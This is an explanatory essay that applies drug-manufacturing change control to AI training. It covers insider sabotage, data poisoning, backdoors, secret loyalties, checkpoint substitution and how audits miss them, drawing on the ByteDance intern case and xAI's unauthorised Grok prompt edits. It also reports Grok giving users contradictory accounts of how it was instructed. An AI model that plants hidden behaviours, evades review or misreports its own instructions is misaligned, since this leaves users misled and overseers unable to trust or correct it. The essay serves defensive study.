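# Change control for AI training: can drug-manufacturing practice catch undisclosed changes by individual researchers?

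## How drug makers control changes, and where a training run can be altered

Change control requires people to document a proposed change to a process, assess its effects and get approval before making it. Drug makers must follow it as part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding quality rules for making medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces those rules in the United States. In the European Union, national inspectorates enforce them and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the inspectorates. A manufacturer must get approval before raising an oven's temperature or lengthening a mixing time, for example, and must keep records that let an inspector work out, years later, who did what to a given batch.

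A large AI model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is one execution of the long process that produces or modifies those weights, and many of an AI developer's employees can reach some part of that process. An undisclosed change is any alteration one of them makes to it without the record or approval that the company's rules require, whether the motive is spite, foreign money or a deadline. Drug makers have spent decades trying to prevent such changes in their own plants, with mixed results, so their controls are an obvious place to look for ways of detecting or deterring them in AI training.

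### Why regulators control the process

Drug makers cannot prove a batch of medicine sound by testing all of it, because most tests destroy the unit. For example, a laboratory has to dissolve a tablet to measure what is in it. Laboratories therefore test a sample, which is weak evidence about rare faults. If a fraction p of the tablets is faulty and a laboratory tests n of them at random, the chance that every tested tablet passes is (1 − p)^n. If 1 percent of the tablets are faulty and the laboratory tests 30, that chance is about 74 percent. The laboratory would need to test about 300 tablets to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty tablet, and about 3,000 if the fault affected one tablet in a thousand. A larger sample also does not help with faults that the test's designers never thought of, such as an unexpected contaminant in a tablet that has the right amount of the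 active ingredient.

American law requires the sampling anyway. Section 211.165 of eCFR's *Part 211—Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the government's online text of the rules for finished medicines, requires a laboratory to test every batch before release, following a written sampling plan with statistical acceptance criteria. But most of Part 211 covers earlier steps, such as who may enter a restricted area, how workers weigh ingredients, and how long a phase of production may last. These controls matter because the thirty tablets that the laboratory tested are good evidence about the rest if every tablet went through the same known steps, but may not be if somebody treated part of the batch differently. Section 211.103, for example, requires workers to calculate the yield at the end of each phase and compare it with the theoretical yield. Either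 too much or too little product triggers an investigation.

Testing a model means sampling its inputs rather than its copies, because every copy of the finished weights is identical. A black-box audit, which tests a model through its inputs and outputs alone, samples from an endless number of possible prompts. The formula still applies, with p now the share of prompts that bring out the fault, and p can be extremely small if somebody has arranged for the fault to appear only in rare circumstances. Sampling statistics also assume that faults occur at random, but a person who knows the tests can choose a fault that the tests will miss, as can an insider in a drug plant.

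### Four controls and the law behind them

GMP starts from the master record, the approved instructions for making a product. Section 211.186 in the eCFR requires one person to prepare, date and sign it by hand, and a second person to independently check, date and sign it. The record contains a complete list of components with their weights, the expected yield with upper and lower limits, and full manufacturing instructions. Under section 211.100, the departments concerned must draft, review and approve any change to a production procedure. The quality unit must then review and approve it as well. This department, which the regulation calls the "quality control unit", is independent of production and also releases or rejects batches.

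Workers must then follow the procedure and document each step as they perform it. If they depart from it, they must record and justify the departure, which drug makers call a deviation. A deviation is a one-off explained afterwards, whereas a change is approved beforehand and alters the instructions for every later batch. The deviation rule has a weakness, because the person best placed to report a deviation is usually the person who committed it.

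Dual sign-off, the rule that a second person must check a step or change and sign for it, partly covers that. Under section 211.101, a second person examines each container of weighed ingredient to confirm that the quality unit released the ingredient and that the weight and label are correct. One worker then adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies the addition. Section 211.188 requires the company to identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it.

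Section 211.68 makes an exception where automated equipment does the weighing or adding, and requires only one person, who checks that the equipment worked properly. That is sensible in a tablet plant, where the checker seldom built the machine. But a training run is automated almost from end to end, so an AI company that copied the drug rule literally would end up with only one signature on the run, quite possibly from the person who wrote the instructions it executed.

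The next control is batch-record review. A batch record documents how workers actually made one batch. It begins with an exact copy of the master record, to which workers add the dates, the equipment, the lot number of each ingredient, the weights, the test results and the yield. Section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review this record against the approved procedures before the batch is released, and section 211.22 gives the unit authority to reject the batch. Any unexplained discrepancy leads to an investigation, which must extend to other batches that the same fault may have affected. In the EU, a named individual called the Qualified Person certifies each batch. When this is done in software, clause 15 of the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the European GMP guide on computerised systems, requires the software to allow only Qualified Persons to certify batches,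 and they must sign electronically.

Reviewers compare documents with other documents, though. If a worker makes up a figure in the batch record and it matches the master record, the reviewer has no reason to object. Audit trails address this by having the system itself keep a time-stamped record of who created, altered or deleted data. In the US, section 11.10(e), in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires companies that keep electronic records to use secure, computer-generated audit trails, and later corrections must not obscure earlier values. Neighbouring provisions limit access to authorised people and, to deter falsification, require written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures.

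According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over some Part 11 provisions, including those on audit trails, but the underlying duties in rules such as Part 211 remain in force. Audit trails are also useful only if someone reads them. Guidance from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, recommends that an independent reviewer check an operation's critical audit trails, together with its other records, before release. *Audit Trail Review required before Each Batch Release?* reproduces the passage.

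Part 211 requires changes to be approved but lets companies decide how. ICH Q10, an international guideline that American and European regulators have adopted, describes change control more fully. In companies that follow it, experts from the relevant departments evaluate each proposed change, putting more effort into riskier ones. After the change is made, someone checks that it achieved its aim and did not harm the product.

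Europe is revising Annex 11, its rules for computerised systems in drug manufacturing. The 2011 text says manufacturers should consider building in audit trails, based on a risk assessment, and should review them regularly. Clause 10 is stricter about changes to the systems themselves, allowing them only in a controlled manner under a defined procedure. The Commission and PIC/S consulted on a replacement between July and October 2025, and PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) describes stronger controls on data integrity, audit trails, electronic signatures and security. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, a consultancy's comparison, lists audit trails as mandatory under the draft for systems that control processes or manage data. Validation, which means showing that the software works as intended, takes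 up the most space in the 2011 version, but *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4* reports that the longest parts of the draft cover security and the management of identities and access.

That draft is not yet law, so the 2011 text still applies. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the inspectors to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, which looks tight. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an industry conference that the inspectors still had about 2,900 comments to go through in April. PIC/S announced the adoption of a different annex in September but had announced nothing on Annex 11 by 12 November. Annex 15, on validation, once had a similar target date, but GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026) now gives its publication date as April 2028.

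### A longer heating step, from request to release

At a hypothetical tablet plant, workers mix powder with liquid and then dry the damp granules in hot air for 30 minutes. Some batches come out too moist and stick to the tablet press, so the production supervisor wants to extend the drying time to 45 minutes.

The supervisor writes and signs a change request giving the current drying time, the proposed drying time and the reason for the change. Part 211 prescribes no form for this, so every company has its own. The quality unit logs the request, and the dryer stays at 30 minutes until the approvals are in.

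Specialists then assess the risks. A chemist who knows the product considers whether another 15 minutes of heat could break down the active ingredient, and whether drier granules will make tablets that crumble. An engineer checks that the dryer can hold its temperature for that long. A regulatory affairs specialist checks whether the drying time appears in the company's approved application for the drug. If it does, the company may have to notify the FDA or wait for its consent. Each specialist signs for the part they assessed. Together they write a plan that sets the number of trial batches, the extra tests and the results that would count as failure. It helps to set these criteria early because people who have spent a month on a change tend to judge its results more leniently.

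The heads of production and engineering sign the approval, and then the quality unit signs it. Section 211.100 requires approval from both the departments and the quality unit. One person prepares the trial version of the master record, a second person checks it, and both sign and date it. If a computer runs the dryer, only an authorised person may enter the new drying time, and the audit trail records who entered it and when.

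Workers now make, say, three trial batches at 45 minutes. The operator signs for the drying step and a second person signs as checker. Workers sample the granules during production, and the quality unit accepts or rejects them under section 211.110. The laboratory tests the finished tablets and stores some for stability testing, because slow breakdown might take months to show up. If the results pass, the quality unit signs the closing report, issues the 45-minute master record and withdraws the old one. From then on, a reviewer in the quality unit compares each finished batch's recorded drying time with the approved limit, goes through the rest of the batch record and signs the release. In Europe the Qualified Person certifies the batch. The whole process has taken about a dozen signatures.

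Now suppose none of this happens, and a night-shift operator, tired of scraping granules off the press, leaves the dryer on for 45 minutes. If the operator writes "45" in the batch record, the reviewer sees a figure outside the limit and starts an investigation. If the operator writes "30", the batch record agrees with the master record and the review finds nothing. Catching the change then depends on whether the second person was in the room or somebody compares the dryer's own log with the batch record. The laboratory may never notice, since the tablets could well pass every test.

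### Where one researcher could alter a training run

The training pipeline consists of the data, code, settings, machines and steps that a training run uses. It corresponds to the production line in drug manufacturing, but one person can intervene at more points in it than in a tablet factory, and can reach most of them from a desk.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that the developer gathers largely from public sources. A researcher could alter which sources go in, how heavily each one is weighted or what the filters let through. Outsiders can plant text where developers will collect it, but they cannot be sure that it will survive the filters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on defending models against tampering, cites work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden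 trigger in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If the collection holds a billion documents and a reviewer reads a million of them at random, the reviewer has a 78 percent chance of seeing none of the 250, and might not recognise one on sight.

Post-training covers the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, using smaller and mostly private datasets, such as examples of good answers. Because the data are private, tampering with them generally takes an insider, who can also study the company's filters before deciding what to add. A single employee has more influence over these datasets than over any other training material, but Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet them less rigorously than web text, because companies expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

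Part of post-training works by trial and error. The model produces answers, a person, a program or another model scores them, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These scores are called reward signals. A researcher who alters the scoring can change what the model learns without adding any documents to the training data, so checking only the datasets would not reveal the change.

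Code and settings deserve different treatment. The code loads the data, computes the updates and saves the results. Settings are the values the code reads when it starts, such as how fast the weights may change, how long the run lasts and which filters are on. Software teams commonly have a colleague review changes to shared code. Settings change from one experiment to the next, often many times a week, and a researcher may be the only person who looks at them. Yet one altered value can matter as much as a new dataset. The machines are also a target. Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks that slow down the training infrastructure outside their scope, but consider them quite plausible.

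A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in a training run. Somebody with the right permissions could edit one or replace it with a different model. Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about crude edits, because developers routinely log the model's error at each checkpoint and would notice sudden damage. They worry more about substitution, because a complete model trained elsewhere may show no damage. Their preferred defence is to fingerprint the weights, sign each checkpoint and verify where it came from at every stage.

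Evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, but its results help the company decide which model to release. A researcher could change the test questions, choose a checkpoint to test because it is likely to score well, or leave a bad result out of the report. The drug rules treat the laboratory as part of the process for this reason. Under section 211.160 in the eCFR, the quality unit must approve changes to test procedures, just as it must for changes to the dryer.

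### Sabotage, hidden behaviour and shortcuts

Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne regard it as relatively easy to detect, since benchmarks and performance monitoring measure what the saboteur damages. That seems right for a finished model but less so for a training run that goes badly, because runs also fail for innocent reasons, and a team can spend a long time hunting for a bug without suspecting that a colleague put it there.

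Hidden behaviour is harder to detect, because the model keeps its abilities and gains something extra. Banerjee and Aarne call this subversion. The mildest case is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. They consider the worst case to be a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model is trained to covertly advance a particular person's or group's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for this, but might acquire both in the near future. They add that the same technique may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. This slightly favours record-keeping as a check, because someone who verifies that every file in a training run had approval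 does not need to know what an unapproved file would have done to the model.

A drug inspector would probably think first of the well-meant shortcut, though it isn't an attack. A researcher might replace a faulty dataset the night before a deadline, skip the review because the reviewer is asleep, and plan to write it up on Monday. The researcher isn't hiding anything, so traces of the change stay in the logs, and the researcher will usually admit to it if asked. Shortcuts are presumably far more common than attacks, though nobody seems to have counted. They can do serious harm themselves, and they also make attacks harder to spot, because a missing form isn't evidence of bad intent when half the team skips the form.

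A reviewer often cannot tell from an edit alone which of these it was. GMP avoids this problem by treating every unrecorded departure as a violation and leaving motive to be examined afterwards.

### What each control assumes about people

Some of the drug maker's controls resemble ordinary computer security measures. Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of safeguards for AI systems, calls for developers to keep an inventory of all data, code and models, minimise internal access to them and protect their integrity in a way that others can verify. It does not include a second person's approval of a change to training. The table pairs each manufacturing control with its nearest equivalent, and the last column gives what must be true of the people involved for the control to work.

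| Control in a drug plant | Nearest equivalent in training | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Master record and justified deviations, sections 211.186 and 211.100 | A plan that fixes data, rewards, code and settings before the run, with a written reason for any departure | Whoever departs from the plan will admit it |
| Change control, section 211.100 and ICH Q10 | Request, risk assessment and approval before anyone alters the pipeline | People ask before they act, and the approvers understand what they approve |
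| Dual sign-off, sections 211.101 and 211.188 | A second researcher checks and signs each change | The second person really looks, and the two are not working together |
| Batch-record review, sections 211.22 and 211.192 | Someone outside the training team compares the run's records with the plan before release | The records are true, and the reviewer can refuse without being overruled |
| Audit trail, section 11.10(e) | Automatic logs of every edit to data, code, settings and checkpoints | Nobody can alter the log or switch it off, and somebody reads it |
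| Access limits, sections 11.10(d) and 211.68 | Permissions on datasets, code and weights, as in Google's catalogue | The people with permission are trustworthy |
| Quarantine and testing of ingredients, section 211.84 | A data manifest: a list of every file in the run, with a hash, or short fingerprint, of each | The file was sound when somebody approved it |
| Tests on a sample of the batch, section 211.165 | Evaluations and black-box audits | Nobody designed the fault to pass the tests |

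Access limits are the least effective control against a researcher making undisclosed changes, because the job requires access. Dual sign-off and audit trails do more, since neither relies on that researcher's honesty. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks in general as moderately likely, and they single out executives, who can often override security controls and may influence the internal review itself. A quality unit is not independent if it reports to the person it is supposed to stop. The drug controls are better suited to junior researchers and engineers, who have hands-on access to data and weights and much less visibility than executives, but cannot overrule anyone.

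The analogy is weakest at the master record, which section 211.186 requires in order to keep batches uniform. A plant may follow the same instructions for years. Researchers train models to try something different, so hardly any two runs share a plan, and a reviewer has no long series of normal runs to compare an odd one with. Putting every experiment through the full procedure for the heating step would halt research. A more realistic version would reserve it for runs whose weights will reach users. But researchers reuse things, and a dataset or checkpoint from a casual experiment can end up in a release run, so the lab would also have to control what goes into those runs, as drug plants do with ingredients. Under section 211.84, each incoming lot stays out of production until the quality unit releases it, however good the supplier's reputation.

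## ByteDance, 2024: an intern accused of tampering with training jobs

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with his own team's training runs. The intern, Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, had been at the company since 2021. According to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, he had been in the group longer than any other intern, and interns led many of its projects. Tian now admits that he interfered with a colleague's programs. He disputes most of the other claims against him, including how long the interference went on, whose work he damaged and why he did it.

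### From dismissal to appeal

The case became public two months after the dismissal. On 18 October 2024, anonymous messages on WeChat claimed that an intern had planted destructive code in a leading company's model training. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) reported that the messages put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors that train models) and tens of millions of dollars. The next day, ByteDance confirmed the interference but called those figures seriously exaggerated. It said that the intern had disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team, and that its online business, commercial projects and large models were unaffected. It did not give its own figure, according to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

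On 5 November, ByteDance sent its staff a disciplinary notice, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in detail in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The notice dated the tampering to June and July 2024 and attributed it to the intern's discontent with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance had ended his internship and reported him to his university and to two business alliances that fight corporate fraud. It also sued him, and Beijing's Haidian District People's Court accepted the case on 25 November (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh (2024) noted that suing an intern, and for so much, is unusual in China.

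In early December, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, gave a best-paper award to an image-generation paper with Tian as first author. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had published the paper with Peking University.

凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the Haidian court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim for wrongful damage and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian must also forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The judgment is unpublished, so outsiders can't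 tell whether the court doubted the amount of damage, Tian's responsibility for it, or something else. None of these outlets dates the ruling or mentions a settlement.

### Conflicting accounts

Tian gave his first full account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. Within 13 hours, a statement of more than 10,000 characters contradicted him, with five former colleagues named in support. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, compares these two accounts with ByteDance's. The table lists the main differences.

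| | ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to late July 2024 |
| Work affected | A research project | One other intern's programs | Two projects: LlamaGen, which generates images, and Goku, which generates video |
| Actions | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Had GPT write a program that stalled or stopped the other intern's jobs | Altered training software and a model file, and disguised the results as random faults |
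| Motive | Discontent with the allocation of resources | Anger at an intern who was stopping colleagues' jobs | Tian's own project was short of GPUs |

Tian says that the other intern had been taking over colleagues' computing resources and that the team's leader did nothing when people complained. He describes his response as a simple kind of justice, but immature and wrong, and says he never lacked GPUs himself. According to the colleagues' statement, however, the projects were competing for GPUs. ByteDance gave Goku about as many GPUs as Tian's project when Goku started in April 2024, then began to favour Goku in June, and the attacks had shifted towards Goku between May and July. Competition for GPUs explains the attacks in that period reasonably well, but it explains those in March less well, because LlamaGen was then a small project using at most 100 GPUs.

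The two sides also disagree about what Tian did after he was accused. Another article by Xu, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million...* (2024), cites a company insider who said Tian had repeatedly denied the tampering, blamed another intern and complained to the police that he had been defamed. Tian denies blaming anyone. He says he asked the police to find out who had written the online posts, and that he had already apologised to colleagues at a large internal meeting in late July 2024.

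Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Tian had just raised nearly $30 million for a start-up valued at $200 million, and the statement includes a warning to investors to check his record. His former colleagues say they lost months of work. Their version is more detailed and draws on internal records and code. 凤凰网 confirmed that two of the people named were joint first authors on Goku, which shows they were in a position to know. But no court is known to have ruled on their specific claims, and Tian had not answered them by mid-October.

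### How the team found the altered code

ByteDance's statement and notice, as the press reported them, do not explain how the company identified Tian. Almost everything public about the discovery comes from the colleagues' statement.

It says that Goku's training runs at first stopped every day or two. Later they could hardly run steadily for two or three hours, and then the loss, a measure of the model's error, began to jump so often that experiments became useless. For the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening. According to 凤凰网, finding the cause took so long because it could have been the hardware, the data, the settings or the code, and when a run recovered after a fix, nobody could be sure that the fix was the reason. A 2024 press report that Wu relays also said that ByteDance's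 machine-learning specialists had failed to find the cause.

Tian was in the group chat where the team discussed these failures and attended the troubleshooting meetings. His colleagues allege that he used what he learned there to adjust the attacks. Anonymous posts in 2024 had already claimed that the culprit sat in meetings "pretending to be clueless" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). The posts are weak corroboration because the same colleagues may have written them.

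The breakthrough came partly by luck on 30 July 2024, when a team member investigating a fault noticed that somebody had altered the data-loading code on one machine. The team found from the machine's login records that only its owner and Tian had used it. Tian told the team's leader that he had only wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July another colleague found a large collection of suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. The people who had been debugging Goku stopped their other work to compare this code with the failures of the previous months. The security team then questioned Tian.

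So the team knew early that something was wrong, but took up to two months by ByteDance's dates, or almost five by the colleagues' dates, to learn that a person was behind it. Once someone noticed the altered code, it took about a day to find strong evidence against a particular person.

### The case against each control

A drug plant would have required a second person's approval for several of the alleged steps. Replacing software on a training machine resembles modifying equipment, and altering a model file that a run depends on resembles tampering with an ingredient. Nobody has said publicly whether ByteDance required a second signature for either. A signature rule might not have helped by itself, because someone who edits the installed files directly never submits the change for a colleague to sign. Enforcing the rule would require configuring the machines to start a run only if two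 people had approved its software.

Hashes could have exposed the problem in March. The colleagues say LlamaGen's training went wrong because Tian had altered the project's copy of a publicly available model. One of LlamaGen's developers downloaded a fresh copy and the trouble stopped, but nobody worked out why. Comparing the hashes of the two copies would have shown within minutes that they differed. That wouldn't have identified who made the change, but it would have given the team a reason to look for a person four months sooner. The colleagues also say the installation scripts restored the dates and ownership details of altered files. Hashes would still have shown that the files had been altered, because a hash is computed from a file's contents.

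Several logs could have pointed to Tian. The statement reproduces an alleged record of code he submitted to ByteDance's internal repository in March 2024. If the record is genuine, a log with his name on it existed long before anyone suspected him. Login records narrowed the search to two people but couldn't show what either had done on the machine, so Tian's explanation was enough to delay the inquiry for a day. An audit trail of edits to the files would have shown this, but ByteDance would have had to store it on a different machine. The statement alleges that the scripts ran with administrator rights, and a person with those rights can usually alter a machine's own logs.

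Access limits would have helped more here than they do against a researcher who alters their own run, because Tian had no obvious need to be on a colleague's machine. An industry insider told Yicai that the breach showed a lack of security measures such as permission isolation, which keeps users out of each other's work. The same person suggested real-time monitoring for abuse of permissions, but warned that this takes a lot of money and coordination between departments.

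Even if Tian's version is right, the controls had a gap. He says he stopped another intern's jobs by hand, and that this intern had been using administrator rights to stop other people's jobs. A manager reading a log of who stopped each job would have identified both interns, and might also have settled the original grievance.

Batch-record review is harder to apply here because it happens before release, and ByteDance says the damaged work was research. A company that reserved full change control for runs whose weights will reach users would probably have exempted LlamaGen, and perhaps Goku in its early months. That is a reason to keep controls that take little effort, such as hashes and automatic logs, on research runs too.

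The investigation may have been the weakest point. GMP gives this job to the quality unit, but here the people whose runs were failing investigated, and they shared every theory with a group that included Tian. According to the statement, they did so out of mutual trust and never considered that one of them might be the cause. An investigator from outside the team could have kept some findings private and would have found it less awkward to ask who had logged in where.

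### Why sabotage was visible and a hidden behaviour might not be

ByteDance's team investigated because its training runs kept failing. The team suspected an innocent fault, which delayed the search for a culprit, but any sabotage that slows a project also creates problems its members can investigate.

A person who plants a hidden behaviour wants the run to succeed. If a fraction f of the training examples is planted, and the model's average error is d higher on them than on the rest, the overall average rises by only f × d. With 250 planted documents among a billion of equal length, and an error ten units higher on each, the average rises by 0.0000025, far less than it normally varies between steps. The effect is larger in post-training, where 250 examples might be one in 400, but the difference in error would usually be much smaller than ten units. Because the run finishes on time and the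 model does well on its benchmarks, nobody starts checking login records.

The colleagues' statement contains one allegation of this quieter sort. It says that Tian's team tested what it believed was his new image generator every day on an internal server, but the model was actually PixArt, which is publicly available. The system allegedly added the word "City" to every prompt so that colleagues could not match its pictures with PixArt's. Testers noticed the outlines of city buildings in the backgrounds but couldn't explain them. According to the statement, the team discovered the substitution only in August 2024, when it reviewed his work after the tampering investigation. Tian did not address this in the podcast. If the allegation is true, daily testing failed to reveal that the team had the wrong model, but a signed checkpoint, traceable to the run that produced it, would have revealed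 the substitution on the first day.

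## xAI's Grok, 2025: changes that skipped review

At ByteDance, a team with full access to its own machines took months to trace the damage to a person. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. In 2025, ordinary users twice noticed something wrong with Grok, and each time xAI blamed a change that nobody had approved.

Both changes were to Grok's system prompt, the text instructions that a deployed model receives along with each user's question. These instructions might set the model's tone or specify which sources it should rely on. Editing them is not training, because the model's weights stay the same. But these are unusually well-documented cases of someone inside an AI company changing a model's behaviour without approval.

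### February: a line about Musk and Trump

On 23 February 2025, an X user posted a line from the instructions Grok used for search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to Futurism's *Get Grokked*, the line came out after a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and then demanded to see its instructions.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said the employee hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

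Babuschkin added that "the system is working as it should", since xAI let users read its prompts. A drug inspector would think poorly of a system in which customers find the fault after release. The prompts were also less open than he suggested. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, pointed out that the prompt included an instruction to Grok not to display it. Babuschkin called this instruction a precaution against the text slipping into answers by accident. In the posts that the press quoted, he did not mention any review the employee should have gone through.

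### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot began to answer questions about unrelated subjects, such as baseball or the renaming of a streaming service, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often promoted and for which there is no evidence. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show and got much the same reply. She told Newsday (2025) that someone had evidently hard-coded the response and had mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

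The remarks stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat printed the statement, in which xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised three remedies:

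- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. But the approved text could also have contributed, because the official prompt that xAI published that day told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

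### Doubts about the "rogue employee"

Many observers doubted xAI's account of the May change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and had not named anyone, and that Musk had repeated claims about violence against white South Africans just after the incident. The Decoder saw a pattern of steering Grok towards Musk's agenda. VentureBeat couldn't tell whether the change was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's statement or a failed experiment. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI did not say what had happened to whoever made the edit.

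Grok gave conflicting explanations. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that Grok gave some users the explanation quoted in the title, but Grok told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. A chatbot can sometimes quote its prompt accurately, as Grok did in February, but its replies can't establish who wrote a line or why.

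Musk's opinions would have given a motive to Musk himself, but also to an employee who shared them or hoped to please him. The public evidence fits either explanation. An audit trail of the prompt would probably settle the question, because it would show whose account made the edit, what changed and whether anyone approved it. xAI may well have such a record, since software teams normally keep one. But xAI has not published it, and no outside investigator is known to have examined it. If a senior person ordered the change, a stricter review rule for ordinary staff would not have prevented it.

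### A review policy and an enforced gate

Whoever was responsible, xAI had a review process and the change reached the public without going through it. A review that employees can skip catches honest mistakes by people who follow the rule, but not changes by someone who wants to avoid the reviewer. Factories have the same problem with dual sign-off when the second person is missing, as at the Japanese drug maker Kobayashi Kako in 2020.

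With an enforced gate, the servers that run Grok would load a new prompt only if an authorised person other than its author had approved that exact text. The servers could check this by comparing the new prompt's hash with that of the approved version. No employee's account could change the live prompt by another route.

Companies usually also want a way to bypass review in an emergency, because somebody may have to fix a harmful prompt when no reviewer is awake. People can easily start using that exception for routine changes. One safer design would alert several colleagues whenever someone used it, and restore the old prompt after an hour unless a second person had approved the new one. Turning off the review requirement should also take two people.

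xAI has not explained how the employee got round its review. They might have had direct access to the live prompt, misused an emergency route or found a careless colleague to approve the change. Each of these would need a different repair, so outsiders can't judge whether the "additional checks" were the right ones.

### July: an update that nobody called unauthorised

xAI's prompts caused trouble again two months later, but this time the company did not blame a rogue employee. Over the 4 July weekend it openly updated Grok's published instructions, telling the bot not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". On 8 July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

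In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" rather than the published lines. It said this was independent of the underlying language model. The update had introduced out-of-date code, which left Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. xAI said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

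Others doubted that a few lines of text could explain so much. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted a colleague's objection that a prompt tweak doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced by Maginative). His account is hard to reconcile with the apology, which said the model was not at fault.

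Whether a change is authorised does not determine whether it is harmful. Dual sign-off on the July update would have achieved little if the second person had only checked that the form was complete. The relevant part of change control is the risk assessment and trial before approval, like the three trial batches at the tablet plant. A trial on a few thousand recent posts, including some extremist ones, might have exposed the problem.

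### What became of the remedies

The July incident was also the first real test of the May promises. Willison found that the instructions xAI blamed had never appeared in its GitHub repository. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. Gruber (2025), another technology writer, observed that publishing the prompts had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May. Like the batch record in which the night-shift operator writes "30", a copy updated by hand documents what the company says it did, and a reader cannot check it against the machine.

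xAI did not abandon publication at that point. It posted further prompt changes in mid-July, including a line telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November comparison of eight AI companies by a nonprofit, found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. But SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page from a site that tracks software projects, gives the repository's age as one year and its last update as six months earlier. Either xAI left its prompts alone for half a year, which would be out of character, or it stopped publishing some of the changes.

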